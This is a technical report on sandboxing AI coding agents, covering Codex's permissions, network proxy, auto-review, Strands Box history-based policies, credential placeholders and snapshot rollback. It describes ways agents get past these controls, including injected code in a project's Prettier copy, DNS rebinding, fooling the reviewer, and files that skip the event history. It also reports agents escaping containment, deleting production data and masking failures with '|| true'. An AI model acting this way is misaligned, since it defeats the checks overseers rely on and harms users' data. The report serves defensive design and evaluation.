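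Under the workspace profile, commands can write inside the project and in the system's temporary directories, so the agent can edit source code without a prompt for every change. The project's `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` directories stay read-only. `.git` contains the version history and git's hooks, which are scripts that git runs automatically, and `.codex` contains Codex's own settings. If an agent could edit a hook, the agent's code would later run outside the sandbox. Protecting `.git` also prevents sandboxed commands from damaging committed work, though they can still damage uncommitted changes. The drawback is that commits need approval, because they write to `.git`.

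Commands can read almost any file the user can. OpenAI allows this because compilers and build tools depend on libraries and settings outside the project. This access also lets a command read a file of API keys in another folder.

The profile turns the network off, which stops commands from uploading what they have read but also stops the agent from downloading packages. Letting commands read most files is reasonably safe only while the network is off, so a user who turns on unrestricted network access to install one package also makes it possible for a command to upload any key it can read.

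With these defaults, the agent at PocketOS could still have read the token, but its `curl` request to Railway would have failed unless someone had approved it or already enabled network access.

Some attacks can succeed without breaking any of the sandbox's limits. In OpenAI's example, an agent adds malicious code to the project's installed copy of Prettier, a program that formats source code. The sandbox allows the write because the copy is in `node_modules`, inside the project. Git often ignores that folder, so the change may not appear in `git status`. If the user's editor runs Prettier whenever a file is saved, the next save runs the malicious code outside the sandbox. OpenAI relies on the model's training to make this unlikely. Training is a reasonable second layer against mistakes, but a prompt injection that gets the agent to write the malicious code has already got past it.

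Users can tighten the profile. OpenAI's *Permissions* shows how to deny access to every file whose name ends in `.env`, where developers often keep passwords, or to the whole disk except the project and a minimal set of system files. More specific rules override broader ones. On Linux and Windows, Codex may have to search for files that match a pattern before the sandbox starts. Users can limit how many folders deep it searches, but matching files below that depth may remain readable.

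### Enforcement on macOS, Linux and Windows

The operating system applies the limits when it starts a command, and every program that the command starts inherits them. On macOS, Codex writes a Seatbelt profile to match the chosen permissions. On Linux, Codex uses seccomp and bubblewrap, a program that gives a process its own restricted view of the file system. It falls back on Landlock for compatibility. The Linux version also works in the Windows Subsystem for Linux.

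Windows itself was harder. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, describes three built-in options that OpenAI rejected:

- AppContainer suits apps that declare in advance what they need, but a coding agent may start almost any program.
- Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine, so it can't work directly on the user's own files and tools. Windows Home doesn't include it.
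- Integrity levels would have meant marking the project as low-trust, which would have let every other low-trust program on the computer write to it.

OpenAI's first version created a security identifier for the sandbox, an identity that Windows can grant or refuse file access. A write succeeded only if both the user and this identifier had permission. This worked well for files, but the network block was weak. Codex set environment variables that directed programs to a dead proxy address. Git and package installers usually followed these settings and failed to connect, but any program could ignore them and open its own connection. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory" and considered it too risky to rely on against hostile code.

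In the current version, Codex creates two extra Windows users and runs commands as one or the other. Firewall rules block all outgoing connections from one of these users, and a program cannot ignore those rules the way it could ignore a variable. However, setup now requires administrator rights, which the first version did not need. An unelevated mode with weaker network isolation remains as a fallback.

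OpenAI writes that Codex refuses to run a command if the platform cannot enforce the chosen policy. This can happen inside a Docker container, where the host may block functions that bubblewrap needs. In that case OpenAI suggests relying on the container for isolation and switching off Codex's own sandbox. It recommends this only for trusted code, since a malicious project could then exfiltrate anything in the container, including the user's Codex credentials.

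OpenAI chose not to run every command in a container or virtual machine from the start because a developer's laptop usually has a one-off collection of tools that takes work to reproduce elsewhere, and some of those tools run only on the host. The drawback is that the commands share the host's kernel.

### The network proxy

A user who turns on the network for commands gives them unrestricted access unless the user also sets up the network proxy, a program on the same machine that forwards permitted traffic. Turning on the proxy alone has no effect because the network stays off. The two settings are easy to confuse, but the only dangerous mistake is turning on the network without the proxy.

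The proxy compares each requested host with a list of rules. It blocks any host the user hasn't allowed, and deny rules always override allow rules. By default it also blocks local and private addresses, so a command can't reach other services on the user's computer or office network.

An attacker could try to get around this last rule with DNS rebinding, in which a host name points to a public address when the proxy checks it and to a private one when the connection opens. The proxy looks up each name before connecting and blocks it if the lookup fails or returns a private address. According to OpenAI, this reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the proxy doesn't ensure that the connection goes to the address it checked. OpenAI recommends additional controls lower in the network for anyone who expects such attacks.

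A longer list of allowed sites also weakens the protection indirectly. GitLab, whose software development platform runs agents in its own sandbox, points out that an agent that takes over an allowed service can use that service's connections too. OpenAI's configuration for its own staff names only a few destinations: it automatically allows OpenAI's domains and a Microsoft login page, and blocks Pastebin, a site where anyone can post text.

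Permission profiles cover only commands that run on the user's machine, not web search, which is a separate tool. By default, web search returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains rather than from live pages. This reduces the agent's exposure to prompt injection, though stored pages can also contain hidden instructions.

MCP servers and app connectors also have their own controls. An agent whose commands have no network access might still send a private file through an email connector. Codex can ask for approval when a connector's tool is marked as having side effects, and it always asks when the tool's annotations mark it as destructive, even if they also mark it as read-only. This rule is cautious, but it doesn't help if a developer has wrongly marked a tool as read-only but not destructive.

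### Requests to leave the sandbox

When a command needs access that the sandbox forbids, Codex can ask the user for permission to run the command outside the sandbox. The user can also tell Codex never to ask, in which case the agent has to work within the sandbox's limits.

The third choice is automatic review, in which a separate agent answers approval requests instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* stresses that this changes only who approves a request. The main agent stays in the same sandbox. Codex's reviewer assesses only actions that would otherwise need a person's approval, whereas Claude Code's auto mode sends most shell commands to its classifier.

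*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user. Manual mode would have interrupted the user for all 720.

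The reviewer considers the risk and whether the user authorised the action. It may approve low- and medium-risk requests, but it approves high-risk ones only with sufficient authorisation and refuses critical ones. If the review fails or times out, the command doesn't run.

The reviewer approved 99.1% of requests in a sample of internal traffic, but this figure is weak evidence of safety. Trębacz and colleagues measured it on requests that users had already approved, and they acknowledge that users sometimes approve commands without understanding them. If a user and the reviewer both approved a dangerous request, the reviewer's approval would count as a success.

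The researchers tested safety on artificial cases. The reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt-injection attacks of three kinds. Its refusal rate for prompt-injection attacks fell to 90.2% when the test also included deletions and data tampering. The researchers attribute most of the extra misses to cases that weren't serious enough to block. These results don't show whether Codex's reviewer is better than auto mode's classifier, because the two companies used different cases.

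An approval can matter more in Codex than in a system without a sandbox, because the approved command may run without the sandbox limits that would have contained it. Permanent approvals are even riskier. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had allowed every command beginning with `python`. One configuration file permanently allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no sandbox and no approvals.

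The reviewer can also make mistakes. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system to provide guarantees. The reviewer also never assesses actions that stay inside the sandbox, so it would not have assessed the altered copy of Prettier.

### Where an agent needs a sandbox

An agent needs a sandbox if it can run unchecked code on a machine that holds more than the task requires. Nearly every coding agent meets this description, since it has to test its code by running it.

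Even a careful reading of a command may not show what it will do. For example, `npm test` runs whatever test script the project defines, and that script could delete the user's photographs. A classifier could read the script too, but the script may load hundreds of packages, some of which may download more code or build new commands as they run.

Classifiers also have a theoretical limit, because no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever delete a file. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the same is true of whether a program will ever finish. A classifier could block every program it cannot fully analyse, but it would then block most tests. A sandbox doesn't have to predict what a script will do, because the kernel blocks the script if it tries to delete the photographs.

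Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, makes the same argument against relying on automatic review alone. He says the checks in Codex and Claude Code appear to work well but depend on a model judging each action correctly. This matters more for people who use small or cheap models, which make more mistakes and are easier to manipulate.

Willison's prototypes keep the agent on the user's computer but send its commands to a Linux virtual machine that contains only the folders the user chooses to share. Those commands can't read the user's other files, as they could with Codex's broad read access. A proxy can add an API key to a request after it leaves the virtual machine, so the agent never has the key. This setup is less convenient because the project's tools have to work in the virtual machine, and programs that need macOS won't.

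OpenAI is stricter about code on servers than on laptops. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises developers to run agent-generated code in isolated machines, to separate users whose data must not mix, and to allow connections only to approved destinations. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex runs in containers. A setup phase can use the network and any secrets the user has configured. Codex then removes the secrets and starts the agent, which is offline by default. This is easier in the cloud because OpenAI builds the environment and doesn't have to adapt to a user's laptop.

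Some agents never run code. Octopus Deploy, a vendor of software deployment tools, distinguishes a developer's local agent, which benefits from a sandbox, from a shared agent that a company builds for one job. The shared agent's model only turns text into text, and its tools are ordinary web services. Octopus Deploy argues that "sandbox" has little meaning for a shared agent because the company can secure those services with the permissions it already uses.

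The PocketOS incident is good evidence for this argument because the damage happened at Railway, not on the developer's computer. For an agent that looks up orders and issues refunds, a payment service that enforces a refund limit is more useful than a separate kernel around the model.

But the argument holds only if the services offer narrow enough permissions, and Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations. Permissions at each service also don't prevent an agent from leaking data by combining several permitted calls. And the argument fails if somebody gives the shared agent a tool that runs Python, because that tool needs a sandbox even if the rest of the agent doesn't.

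### Codex's defaults and NVIDIA's list

NVIDIA's red team lists three mandatory and six recommended controls for coding agents. The table compares them with Codex's workspace profile on a user's own computer.

| Control | NVIDIA's rating | Codex by default |
|---|---|---|
| Block network access except to known destinations | Mandatory | Yes for commands, which have no network access |
| Block writes outside the project | Mandatory | Mostly; temporary directories are writable, and a user can approve other writes |
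| Block all writes to agent configuration files | Mandatory | Partly; `.codex` and `.agents` are read-only, but other tools' files, such as `.cursorrules`, are not |
| Block reads outside the project | Recommended | No, but a custom profile can |
| Sandbox the whole editor and everything it starts | Recommended | No, only Codex's commands |
| Give the sandbox its own kernel | Recommended | No |
| Require approval each time an action breaks the limits | Recommended | Partly; users can write rules that approve a type of command permanently |
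| Keep secrets out of the agent's reach | Recommended | No, files containing keys may be readable |
| Stop code and secrets from building up in the sandbox | Recommended | No, commands work in the user's existing environment |

Codex comes close to implementing the mandatory controls but omits most of the recommended ones. Nearly all the omissions result from OpenAI's decision to let the agent work in the developer's existing environment.

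The two companies also disagree about approval. NVIDIA wants some limits that no approval can override, including the ban on editing an agent's configuration. Otherwise, a user tired of prompts may approve a change that weakens every later check. Codex leaves more decisions to the user by default, though a company can impose stricter rules on its staff.

### Sandboxes that fail open

A sandbox fails closed if the program won't run without it, as Codex does when it can't enforce a policy. It fails open if the program runs anyway. Failing open lets work continue, but the user may not realise that the protection is gone.

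GitLab's agents work through tasks called flows on a GitLab Runner, a program that carries out automated jobs. A sandbox restricts each flow to approved network destinations, lets it write only to its working directory and `/tmp`, and blocks it from reading the user's SSH keys. The sandbox uses Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime, which has to be present in the job's container image, and the job needs permission to create the separate user and file-system views that the sandbox depends on. By default, the agents fail open, meaning that a flow runs without the sandbox if the sandbox can't start.

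If either condition fails, the flow runs with no sandbox and the network rules no longer apply. The only sign is a warning in the job log. The flow can still finish successfully, so a developer who checks only the result has no reason to open the log.

GitLab 19.6 added a setting that makes the job fail instead. The owner of a top-level group can turn it on for every project in the group, and individual projects can't override it. GitLab acknowledges that the check has a gap. It looks for the sandbox program in the job, but a project that uses a custom image or setup script supplies that program itself, so a job could pass with a program that has the right name but doesn't isolate anything.

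Codex users can also lose protection without noticing. Permission profiles replace an older group of settings, and the two don't combine. If the older `sandbox_mode` setting appears in any configuration file that Codex loads, Codex normally ignores the user's chosen default profile. Someone who has denied access to password files could lose that rule because of a forgotten line in another file, while the sandbox keeps running with different limits.

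The safest way to check a sandbox is to attempt something it should block. GitLab recommends a test flow that prints evidence of what it can reach. Codex has a `codex sandbox` command that runs any program under the sandbox, so a user can try to read a forbidden file or open a web page. The test needs repeating after a change to the configuration, the container image or the operating system.

### Trusted programs outside the boundary

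A sandbox can also fail even when it is in place. IlSoftware.it's *Codex evade dalla sandbox e riesce a eseguire comandi sul PC host* reports that in 2026 OpenAI fixed two flaws that had let code get past Codex's limits, and that both arose because part of the enforcement ran inside the environment it was meant to control.

The most serious failure of the year happened in July, when models in an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped containment and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a commentary for SC Media, Ziv Karliner, chief executive of Pillar Security, notes that the test used reduced safeguards and didn't resemble a typical company's use of agents. The incident therefore doesn't show how often a coding agent would escape, but it shows that agents can cross a boundary and harm an outside organisation.

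Karliner's company sells security for AI agents, so it benefits from concern about such failures. Its researchers have also presented seven case studies of sandbox escapes in popular coding tools. These escapes resulted from how restricted agents interacted with trusted software outside their sandboxes. Karliner concludes that the security boundary has to include every system that can receive, trust or act on what the agent produces.

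OpenAI's Prettier example has the same structure. The sandbox limits the process that writes the file, but the editor that later runs it has the user's full permissions. Build scripts, shell start-up files and package installers can also carry an agent's code out of the sandbox. So can a shared repository, if a colleague downloads the project and runs it on an unprotected computer.

Making all these files read-only would stop the agent from doing much of its job, since a developer may ask it to fix a build script. Sandboxing the whole editor, as NVIDIA recommends, would contain the altered Prettier because the formatter would also run under limits. When code moves to another machine, that machine needs its own protection. For example, an automated build should test an agent's changes without the credentials that publish the finished software, and somebody should review the changes before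 a job with those credentials runs them.

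## Strands Box: rules that depend on what the agent has already done

Strands Box, an open-source sandbox from Amazon Web Services (AWS), can allow web requests until the agent reads something private and deny them afterwards. Codex's permission profiles apply the same rules to every command, whatever the agent has already read. AWS released Strands Box as a developer preview in October 2026. It runs only on Macs with Apple silicon so far, though AWS plans to support Linux, according to Help Net Security's *Strands Box*.

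### Four checkpoints and one history

Strands Box uses Seatbelt, as Codex does on macOS, to confine the agent. The agent's actions then go through four checkpoints:

- a shell interpreter, which runs shell commands
- a Python interpreter, which runs Python code
- a broker, which passes calls to MCP servers
- a gateway, which forwards network traffic

Each checkpoint submits the action to the same policy engine, the Dogwood Local Engine, which denies it unless a rule permits it. All four checkpoints write to one shared event history. Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer who wrote *Agent Safety is a Box* (January 2026), explains that the sandbox exists to stop the agent from bypassing the policy engine.

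A harness that checks only tool calls cannot control what a script does once it starts. Strands Box can send the script's own actions, such as opening a file, through the policy engine while the script runs.

The engine's rules are written in Dogwood, a policy language that AWS released in August 2026. Dogwood builds on Cedar, an older AWS language whose rules depend only on the current request. As AWS explains, Dogwood rules can also refer to an agent's past actions and their outcomes. InfoQ (2026) reports that existing Cedar policies work in Dogwood unchanged. Both languages allow a request only if a "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule overrides it.

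### How one read changes a later verdict

Help Net Security gives the example of a rule that blocks outbound web requests after the agent reads a file from a customer-data directory. Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a customer report shows the wrong totals. The other rules permit the agent to read the project and the customer data, and to fetch pages from a documentation site. The history might then develop like this:

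| Step | Action | Checkpoint | Verdict | History afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetch a documentation page | Network gateway | Allow | Web request |
| 2 | Display `report.py` with a shell command | Shell interpreter | Allow | Web request, project read |
| 3 | Run a script that opens `customers/march.csv` | Python interpreter | Allow | Web request, project read, customer read |
| 4 | Fetch the same page again | Network gateway | Deny | Web request, project read, customer read, denied request |

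The requests in steps 1 and 4 are identical, but only the permit rule applies in step 1. By step 4 the history contains a customer read, so the forbid rule also applies and overrides the permit. If the agent had opened the customer file with a shell command instead of a script, the shell interpreter would have recorded the read and step 4 would have had the same result. A gateway that kept only its own records would have missed the read in either case.

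This rule blocks the outbound communication that the lethal trifecta needs. It would work even if a prompt injection had completely compromised the model, and even if the agent had encoded the customer data to disguise it, because it doesn't depend on what the request contains.

For the same reason, the rule blocks harmless requests, such as the agent's attempt in the example to reread a documentation page. If the harness also runs inside the sandbox, its requests to the model provider leave through the gateway, so the operator would have to exempt the provider's address to keep the agent working. The provider could then receive any customer data in the model's context. A rule that covers only web requests also wouldn't stop the agent from emailing the data through an MCP server, so the operator would need a second rule for the broker.

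The operator must also decide how long a read should count. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's hosted platform for agents, also uses Dogwood. According to its documentation, each condition covers only events within a set time window. With a one-hour window, an agent that read customer data at 10:00 could send it out at 11:01, even though the data might still be in its context.

According to AWS, a rule in AgentCore can refer only to the history of its policy session. This could create another gap. If an agent copied customer records into the project folder, an agent in a later session could read the copy there, and that session's history would contain no read from the customer directory.

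### Rules that count, and rules that require an earlier step

In AWS's walkthrough of Strands Box, an agent that responds to technical incidents may post to Slack, a workplace messaging service, three times in ten minutes. If $H$ is the history and $t_e$ is the time of event $e$ in minutes, the rule permits a new post at time $t$ when

$$\left|\{e \in H : e \text{ is a Slack post and } t - 10 < t_e \le t\}\right| < 3.$$

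Suppose the agent posts at 10:00, 10:03 and 10:06. If it tries again at 10:08, it gets an HTTP 403 (forbidden) error with the name of the rule, so it can tell that it should wait instead of looking for a fault in its request. By 10:11 the first post has dropped out of the window, and the agent can post again.

The same method can limit spending. Brooker's example is a $100 daily cap on a payments API. The cap limits the damage without anyone having to judge each payment, though an attacker who controlled the agent could still take up to $100 every day.

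Other rules require an earlier step. A sample rule in AWS's AgentCore documentation lets an agent transfer money to an account only if a balance lookup returned that account's ID within the past hour. If the agent looked up an account at 10:00, it could transfer money there at 10:30 but not at 11:05. The rule would catch an account number that the model had made up or copied wrongly. It is weaker against prompt injection, because an attacker could instruct the agent to look up the attacker's account first, if the lookup tool accepts that account.

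Brooker also suggests letting an agent run `git push` only after tests pass. The rule needs careful wording, because if any earlier pass were enough, the agent could run the tests, change the code and push the untested version.

All these rules depend on an accurate history. InfoQ lists what Dogwood needs from the system around it, including trusted timestamps, authenticated events, consistent names and durable storage. A wrong clock could drop a recent Slack post from the ten-minute window. If a developer renamed the posting tool from `post` to `send`, a rule that counted `post` events would count none. If a crash erased the record that the agent had read customer data, the agent could use the web again.

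InfoQ adds that operators need a retention policy because tool-call histories contain sensitive data, and that one customer's history must never reach another customer. AWS offers Dogwood's reference interpreter only for exploring and testing the language, not for making decisions in production.

### Placeholder and per-call credentials

The network gateway also keeps some credentials away from the agent. For each API key the user has configured, the agent receives a placeholder token. The agent puts the placeholder in its request, and the gateway replaces it with the real key as the request leaves. The gateway itself signs requests to AWS services. If the agent prints all its environment variables, the output contains only placeholders for the configured API keys.

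NVIDIA recommends this approach, which it calls secret injection. Anthropic's reason for a similar design, quoted by Willison (2026), is that credentials that never enter the sandbox can't be exfiltrated from it, whether the cause is a user, the model or an attacker. The protection depends on which requests the gateway inserts the key into. If it replaced the placeholder in every request, an agent that sent the placeholder to an attacker's server would expose the real key.

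An agent given a placeholder instead of a key can still use the key through the gateway. Nav, Norway's labour and welfare administration, points out that a confined coding agent can damage anything its token can reach, such as a project's main branch and its published releases. Nav's sandbox therefore adds rules for particular commands. The agent can commit code and create branches, but the sandbox blocks it from merging pull requests, deleting repositories or publishing releases through `gh`, GitHub's command-line program. It also blocks any `gh` command that its rules don't yet cover.

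Placeholders might not have protected the token at PocketOS, because they replace only the keys a user configures, and that token was in a file unrelated to the task. If the agent could read the file, it would have found the real value. The deletion would then have failed only if the rules denied requests to Railway or that specific operation.

Another open-source sandbox, Nono, gives each tool call its own credentials. Help Net Security's *Nono* describes a feature that gives a tool a "phantom" credential, access to the files its task needs, and a connection to the required network addresses, all of which expire when the call finishes. A proxy outside the sandbox fetches the real credential from secure storage, such as the operating system's keychain, and adds it only to requests for the approved service.

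Suppose an agent runs a project's tests and then uploads the finished program. Nono could give the upload call a credential for the release server and give the test call none, so malicious code in a test could not use the credential. A phantom credential left in a log would be useless after the upload finished. But during the upload, the tool could still do anything that the real credential and the approved address allowed.

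Per-call limits and history rules stop different attacks. If one script tried to read customer data and send it out, Nono could block the connection because the script's task didn't need it. If the agent instead read the data in one call and sent it out in another, each call might be legitimate by itself, so a system would need a record of the first call to block the second.

### More code to trust, and rules that are hard to write

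Brooker concedes that Strands Box increases the trusted computing base, the code that must work correctly for the protection to hold. Its interpreters and the programs that intercept network protocols are complex, and a bug in them could let an agent bypass the policy. For example, if the shell interpreter recorded a file path exactly as the agent typed it, the agent might read customer data through a link in the project folder without triggering the rule. AWS wrote this code in Rust, which prevents many memory errors, and tested it with fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs. Neither measure rules out logic errors like the one in this example.

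Brooker also acknowledges that Dogwood policies can look hard to read and write. The AgentCore rule for money transfers takes one sentence to explain, but its code combines two long action names, a resource identifier, a time condition and a comparison between an earlier output and the current input. Brooker says leading coding agents already write such policies well, and AWS supplies instructions to help them. A person still has to check the result, and someone who couldn't have written the rule may miss a gap in it, such as covering web requests but not email.

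AWS has since released a preview of Greenlight, a service that helps with this check. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), a language model drafts policies from a company's procedures, security standards and tool-call logs. Greenlight then applies automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to determine whether a statement follows from given rules and assumptions. It can flag conflicting rules and find paths to resources the agent should not reach, without testing every path. Teams can deploy the approved policies to Strands Box.

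Automated reasoning can show that a set of rules never permits a certain request, but only people at the company can decide whether the rules should permit it. Greenlight also shows which recorded calls a proposed rule would have blocked. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes a similar feature in AgentCore, a log-only mode that shows a rule's verdicts before they take effect. Both features are good for finding false alarms but less useful for finding attacks that a rule would miss, since records of ordinary work may contain no attacks.

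### Files that bypass the history

Users can grant an agent direct access to files by listing them in `box.toml`, the sandbox's configuration file. The operating system still enforces the limits on these files, but reads and writes to them never reach the policy engine or the event history. Direct access is probably faster, because the agent doesn't have to wait for a policy decision each time it opens a file.

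It can also disable a rule. Suppose the operator in the earlier example had granted the customer-data folder directly. The script in step 3 would have opened the file without creating an event. At step 4, the history would have contained only the first web request and the project read, so the policy engine would have allowed the second request. Because the engine would have applied its rules correctly, no error would have warned the operator that the customer-data rule no longer worked.

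The missing events would also mislead someone investigating a leak, because the history might show an outgoing request but not the read that preceded it. A missing read is evidence that the agent didn't open the file only if the file was not on the direct-grant list at the time, so operators should keep a copy of `box.toml` with each session's history. Greenlight can propose new rules from records of recent activity, but records from Strands Box would lack the same reads and writes.

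Help Net Security advises leaving any file that a rule should govern off the direct-grant list, so that the agent has to reach it through the interpreters. This is easy for a separate folder of customer data, but harder for credentials scattered through a project. A coding agent opens project files constantly, so a developer has good reason to grant the whole project folder directly. If that folder contains a forgotten production token, the agent can read it and the history won't record the read.

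## Snapshots and rollback for state-changing commands

A policy engine like the one in Strands Box has to evaluate an action before it runs. If the harness first takes a snapshot, a saved copy of the files a command could change, it can run the command and undo the changes afterwards. This helps most with build scripts and other commands whose effects are hard to predict from their text.

### Commands as transactions

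In *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, Yan (2025) borrows the database concept of a transaction, a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. Yan's sandbox sorts commands into three classes. Safe commands, such as `ls` and `git status`, only read or carry little risk. Unsafe commands, such as `mkfs` (which formats a disk), are destructive. Uncertain commands, such as `pip install` (which installs Python packages) and `sed -i` (which edits files in place), change state in ways that may be fine.

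The sandbox then follows these steps:

1. If the command is unsafe, refuse it and return an error.
2. If it is safe, run it immediately, without a snapshot.
3. If it is uncertain, copy the workspace and then run the command.
4. If the command ends with a non-zero exit code, the usual signal for failure, restore the copy and tell the agent.
5. If the exit code is zero, delete the copy and return the output.

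Yan tested a prototype on a Python project of about 250 MB. The agent used Minimind-MoE, a tiny language model with about 26 million parameters. Half of the ten scenarios were ordinary and half were adversarial, with syntax errors, destructive logic or conflicting packages. Yan reports that in 20 attempts for each of four categories, the sandbox ran every read-only command, blocked every blacklisted one, rolled back every failed change and kept every valid one.

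These perfect scores are weak evidence. A fixed list should always block the commands on it, so the 20 refusals are no evidence about destructive commands missing from the list. Even 20 independent successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%, and the 80 attempts presumably repeat the same ten scenarios. Yan also notes that small models sometimes kept retrying a command after the sandbox refused it.

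The sandbox increased the time for a `pip install` by 39%, from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds, although Yan reports the extra 1.82 seconds as an overhead of 14.5%. Most of the delay comes from copying the 250 MB workspace, so a `sed -i` that normally takes a few milliseconds would also take nearly two seconds.

### A failed installation and a successful mistake

Suppose `pip install` stops with an error after replacing two of a project's packages. The project now has old and new versions that may not work together. The exit code is non-zero, so the sandbox restores the copy it made before the install, and the agent can try again from a known state.

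This works only if pip was writing inside the workspace, such as to a virtual environment in the project folder. If it was writing to a system-wide folder, the half-finished installation would remain after the rollback. Agents often do damage outside the project. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 207 incidents and exploit demonstrations. Among those with a known scope, 29% harmed system files or the user's other files. Git has a similar gap because it doesn't track files outside the repository or files the user has told it to ignore.

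Suppose the user asks the agent to delete old test data, and the agent runs `rm -r data/customers` instead of `rm -r data/customers_test`. The sandbox classes the command as uncertain and takes a snapshot before running it. The deletion succeeds with exit code zero, so the sandbox commits the change by deleting the snapshot, which contained a full copy of the customer data. The exit code doesn't show whether the agent named the right folder.

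Exit codes can also trigger an unwanted rollback. A test run that finds a bug normally exits with a non-zero code, so the sandbox would discard any test report, even though the agent may need it to fix the bug. Agents can also hide failures by accident. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reproduces a script by Codex that ends in `|| true`, which makes the shell report success even if the last step fails.

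### Checking the effects before keeping them

A better trigger would compare what the command did with what the user asked for. *Shall We Approve?* describes Caper, a system that does this. In the paper's main example, `make clean && make` deletes only build files in one project but deletes source code and git history in another, because each project defines `clean` for itself.

Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's container, then runs the command there with the network off, recording system calls and holding back the output. It gives a second language model, the approver, a short report listing changed files, attempted connections and credential reads. If the approver accepts the effects, Caper keeps them and releases the output. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason but not the output, so a password that the blocked command printed never reaches the agent's model.

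The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command.

| Approver | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Claude Code's auto mode, with an OpenAI model as classifier | 62.7% | 3.9% |
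| Caper's approver, given only the conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same approver, given predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same approver, given observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting a command's effects prevented at least as much harm as observing them, but it also led the approver to block most of the harmless twins. Running the command mainly helped the approver approve harmless commands with confidence.

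The approver still has to interpret the report correctly. With a weaker model in that role, adding observed effects cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. In the customer-data example, the report would list the deleted files, and the approver would have to realise that they weren't test data. The tests didn't include an attacker who adapts to Caper, for example by writing a tool that detects the sandbox and does its damage later.

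On 682 tasks from SABER, Caper reduced the share that ended in harm from 19.7% to 6.7%. Agents also safely completed fewer of the tasks, 48.6% instead of 57.4%, because they declined or paused more often. Snapshots and tracing added about 0.5 seconds to each allowed command and 1.5 seconds to each blocked one. The approver took a median of 3.2 seconds to decide, about the same as without the report.

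A person can also decide whether to keep an agent's changes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents YoloFS, a file system that keeps all of an agent's changes in a staging area until the user commits them. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can undo its own mistakes. The agent did so in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden damage. In one of the other three, a deployment script deleted the source folder, and the agent noticed but considered this normal. The deletion was still only staged, so a user could have rejected it.

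Agents did less well in the larger test by Caper's developers. With YoloFS, they undid changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and 33 of the other 36 ended in harm. A final review might have caught some of these, but users may approve a long list of changes as carelessly as they approve permission prompts. Some damage is also noticed late. In 10% of the misuse reports where the user's awareness is known, the user realised only later. A snapshot that lasts only until the command exits, or until the user commits, would be gone by then.

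Sandlock, the sandbox by Wang and Zheng, offers a similar choice for single commands. It redirects a command's writes to a separate directory, and the command's reads draw on both that directory and the original files. When the command exits, Sandlock can merge the changes, discard them or keep them separate for inspection. According to Docs.rs' *sandlock-cli 0.8.3*, the ordinary copy-on-write mode commits changes when the command succeeds, so it would probably make the wrong-directory deletion permanent, as Yan's sandbox would. The `--dry-run` option runs the command, lists the files it would change and then discards the changes.

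A user who likes the result of a dry run has to run the command again, and the second run may behave differently, for example if a newer version of a package has come out. Setting the changes aside avoids this because the user inspects the same files that Sandlock would later merge.

### DeltaBox's millisecond checkpoints

Copying a whole project before each command is wasteful because most commands change very little. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) found that a coding agent's average step changed about 0.005% of the file data and 12.2% of the process memory, so their sandbox saves only the changes.

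DeltaBox saves the state of files by making the current layer read-only and putting an empty writable layer on top. Later edits go into the new layer and leave the older versions unchanged, so a rollback only has to switch back to the earlier layers. DeltaBox also restores the running program's memory, because the program could otherwise continue with information about files that the rollback had removed. At each checkpoint, DeltaBox makes a paused copy of the process, which takes little time because the copy at first shares most of its memory with the original.

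Dong and colleagues replayed recorded attempts to fix real software bugs, in which the agent tried many alternatives and often went back to an earlier state. The recordings averaged 26.4 checkpoints and 27.8 restores each. The baselines, E2B and CubeSandbox, snapshot whole virtual machines.

| System | Mean time per checkpoint | Mean time per restore |
|---|---|---|
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
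| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |

A DeltaBox restore takes 9.29 ms if the paused process is no longer in memory. Checkpoints run while the agent waits for the model's next response, so they add no delay. Saving and restoring state took 41.5% of the total time with E2B and 46.3% with CubeSandbox, but only 1–2% with DeltaBox.

DeltaBox does not check whether a change is harmful. Dong and colleagues built it for search and model training, where another program triggers the rollback. But low-overhead checkpoints make it practical to keep a snapshot after a command succeeds, so the owner of the customer data could recover it hours later. Storage still limits how many checkpoints a system can keep. Without a limit on saved processes, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints.

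DeltaBox restores files in the task's repository but not elsewhere in the virtual machine, so a system-wide package installation would also survive a DeltaBox rollback.

### What a wrong label costs

Classification saves time when snapshots are slow. In one typical recording, 77% of DeltaBox's checkpoints followed read-only commands. If an agent ran 100 commands with that mix and Yan's sandbox took a snapshot before each one, the snapshots would add about 182 seconds. Skipping them for the 77 read-only commands would reduce this to about 42 seconds. DeltaBox would take about one second to make all 100 checkpoints, mostly while the agent was waiting anyway. It can skip checkpoints after read-only commands, but this mainly saves memory, and Dong and colleagues leave the option off by default.

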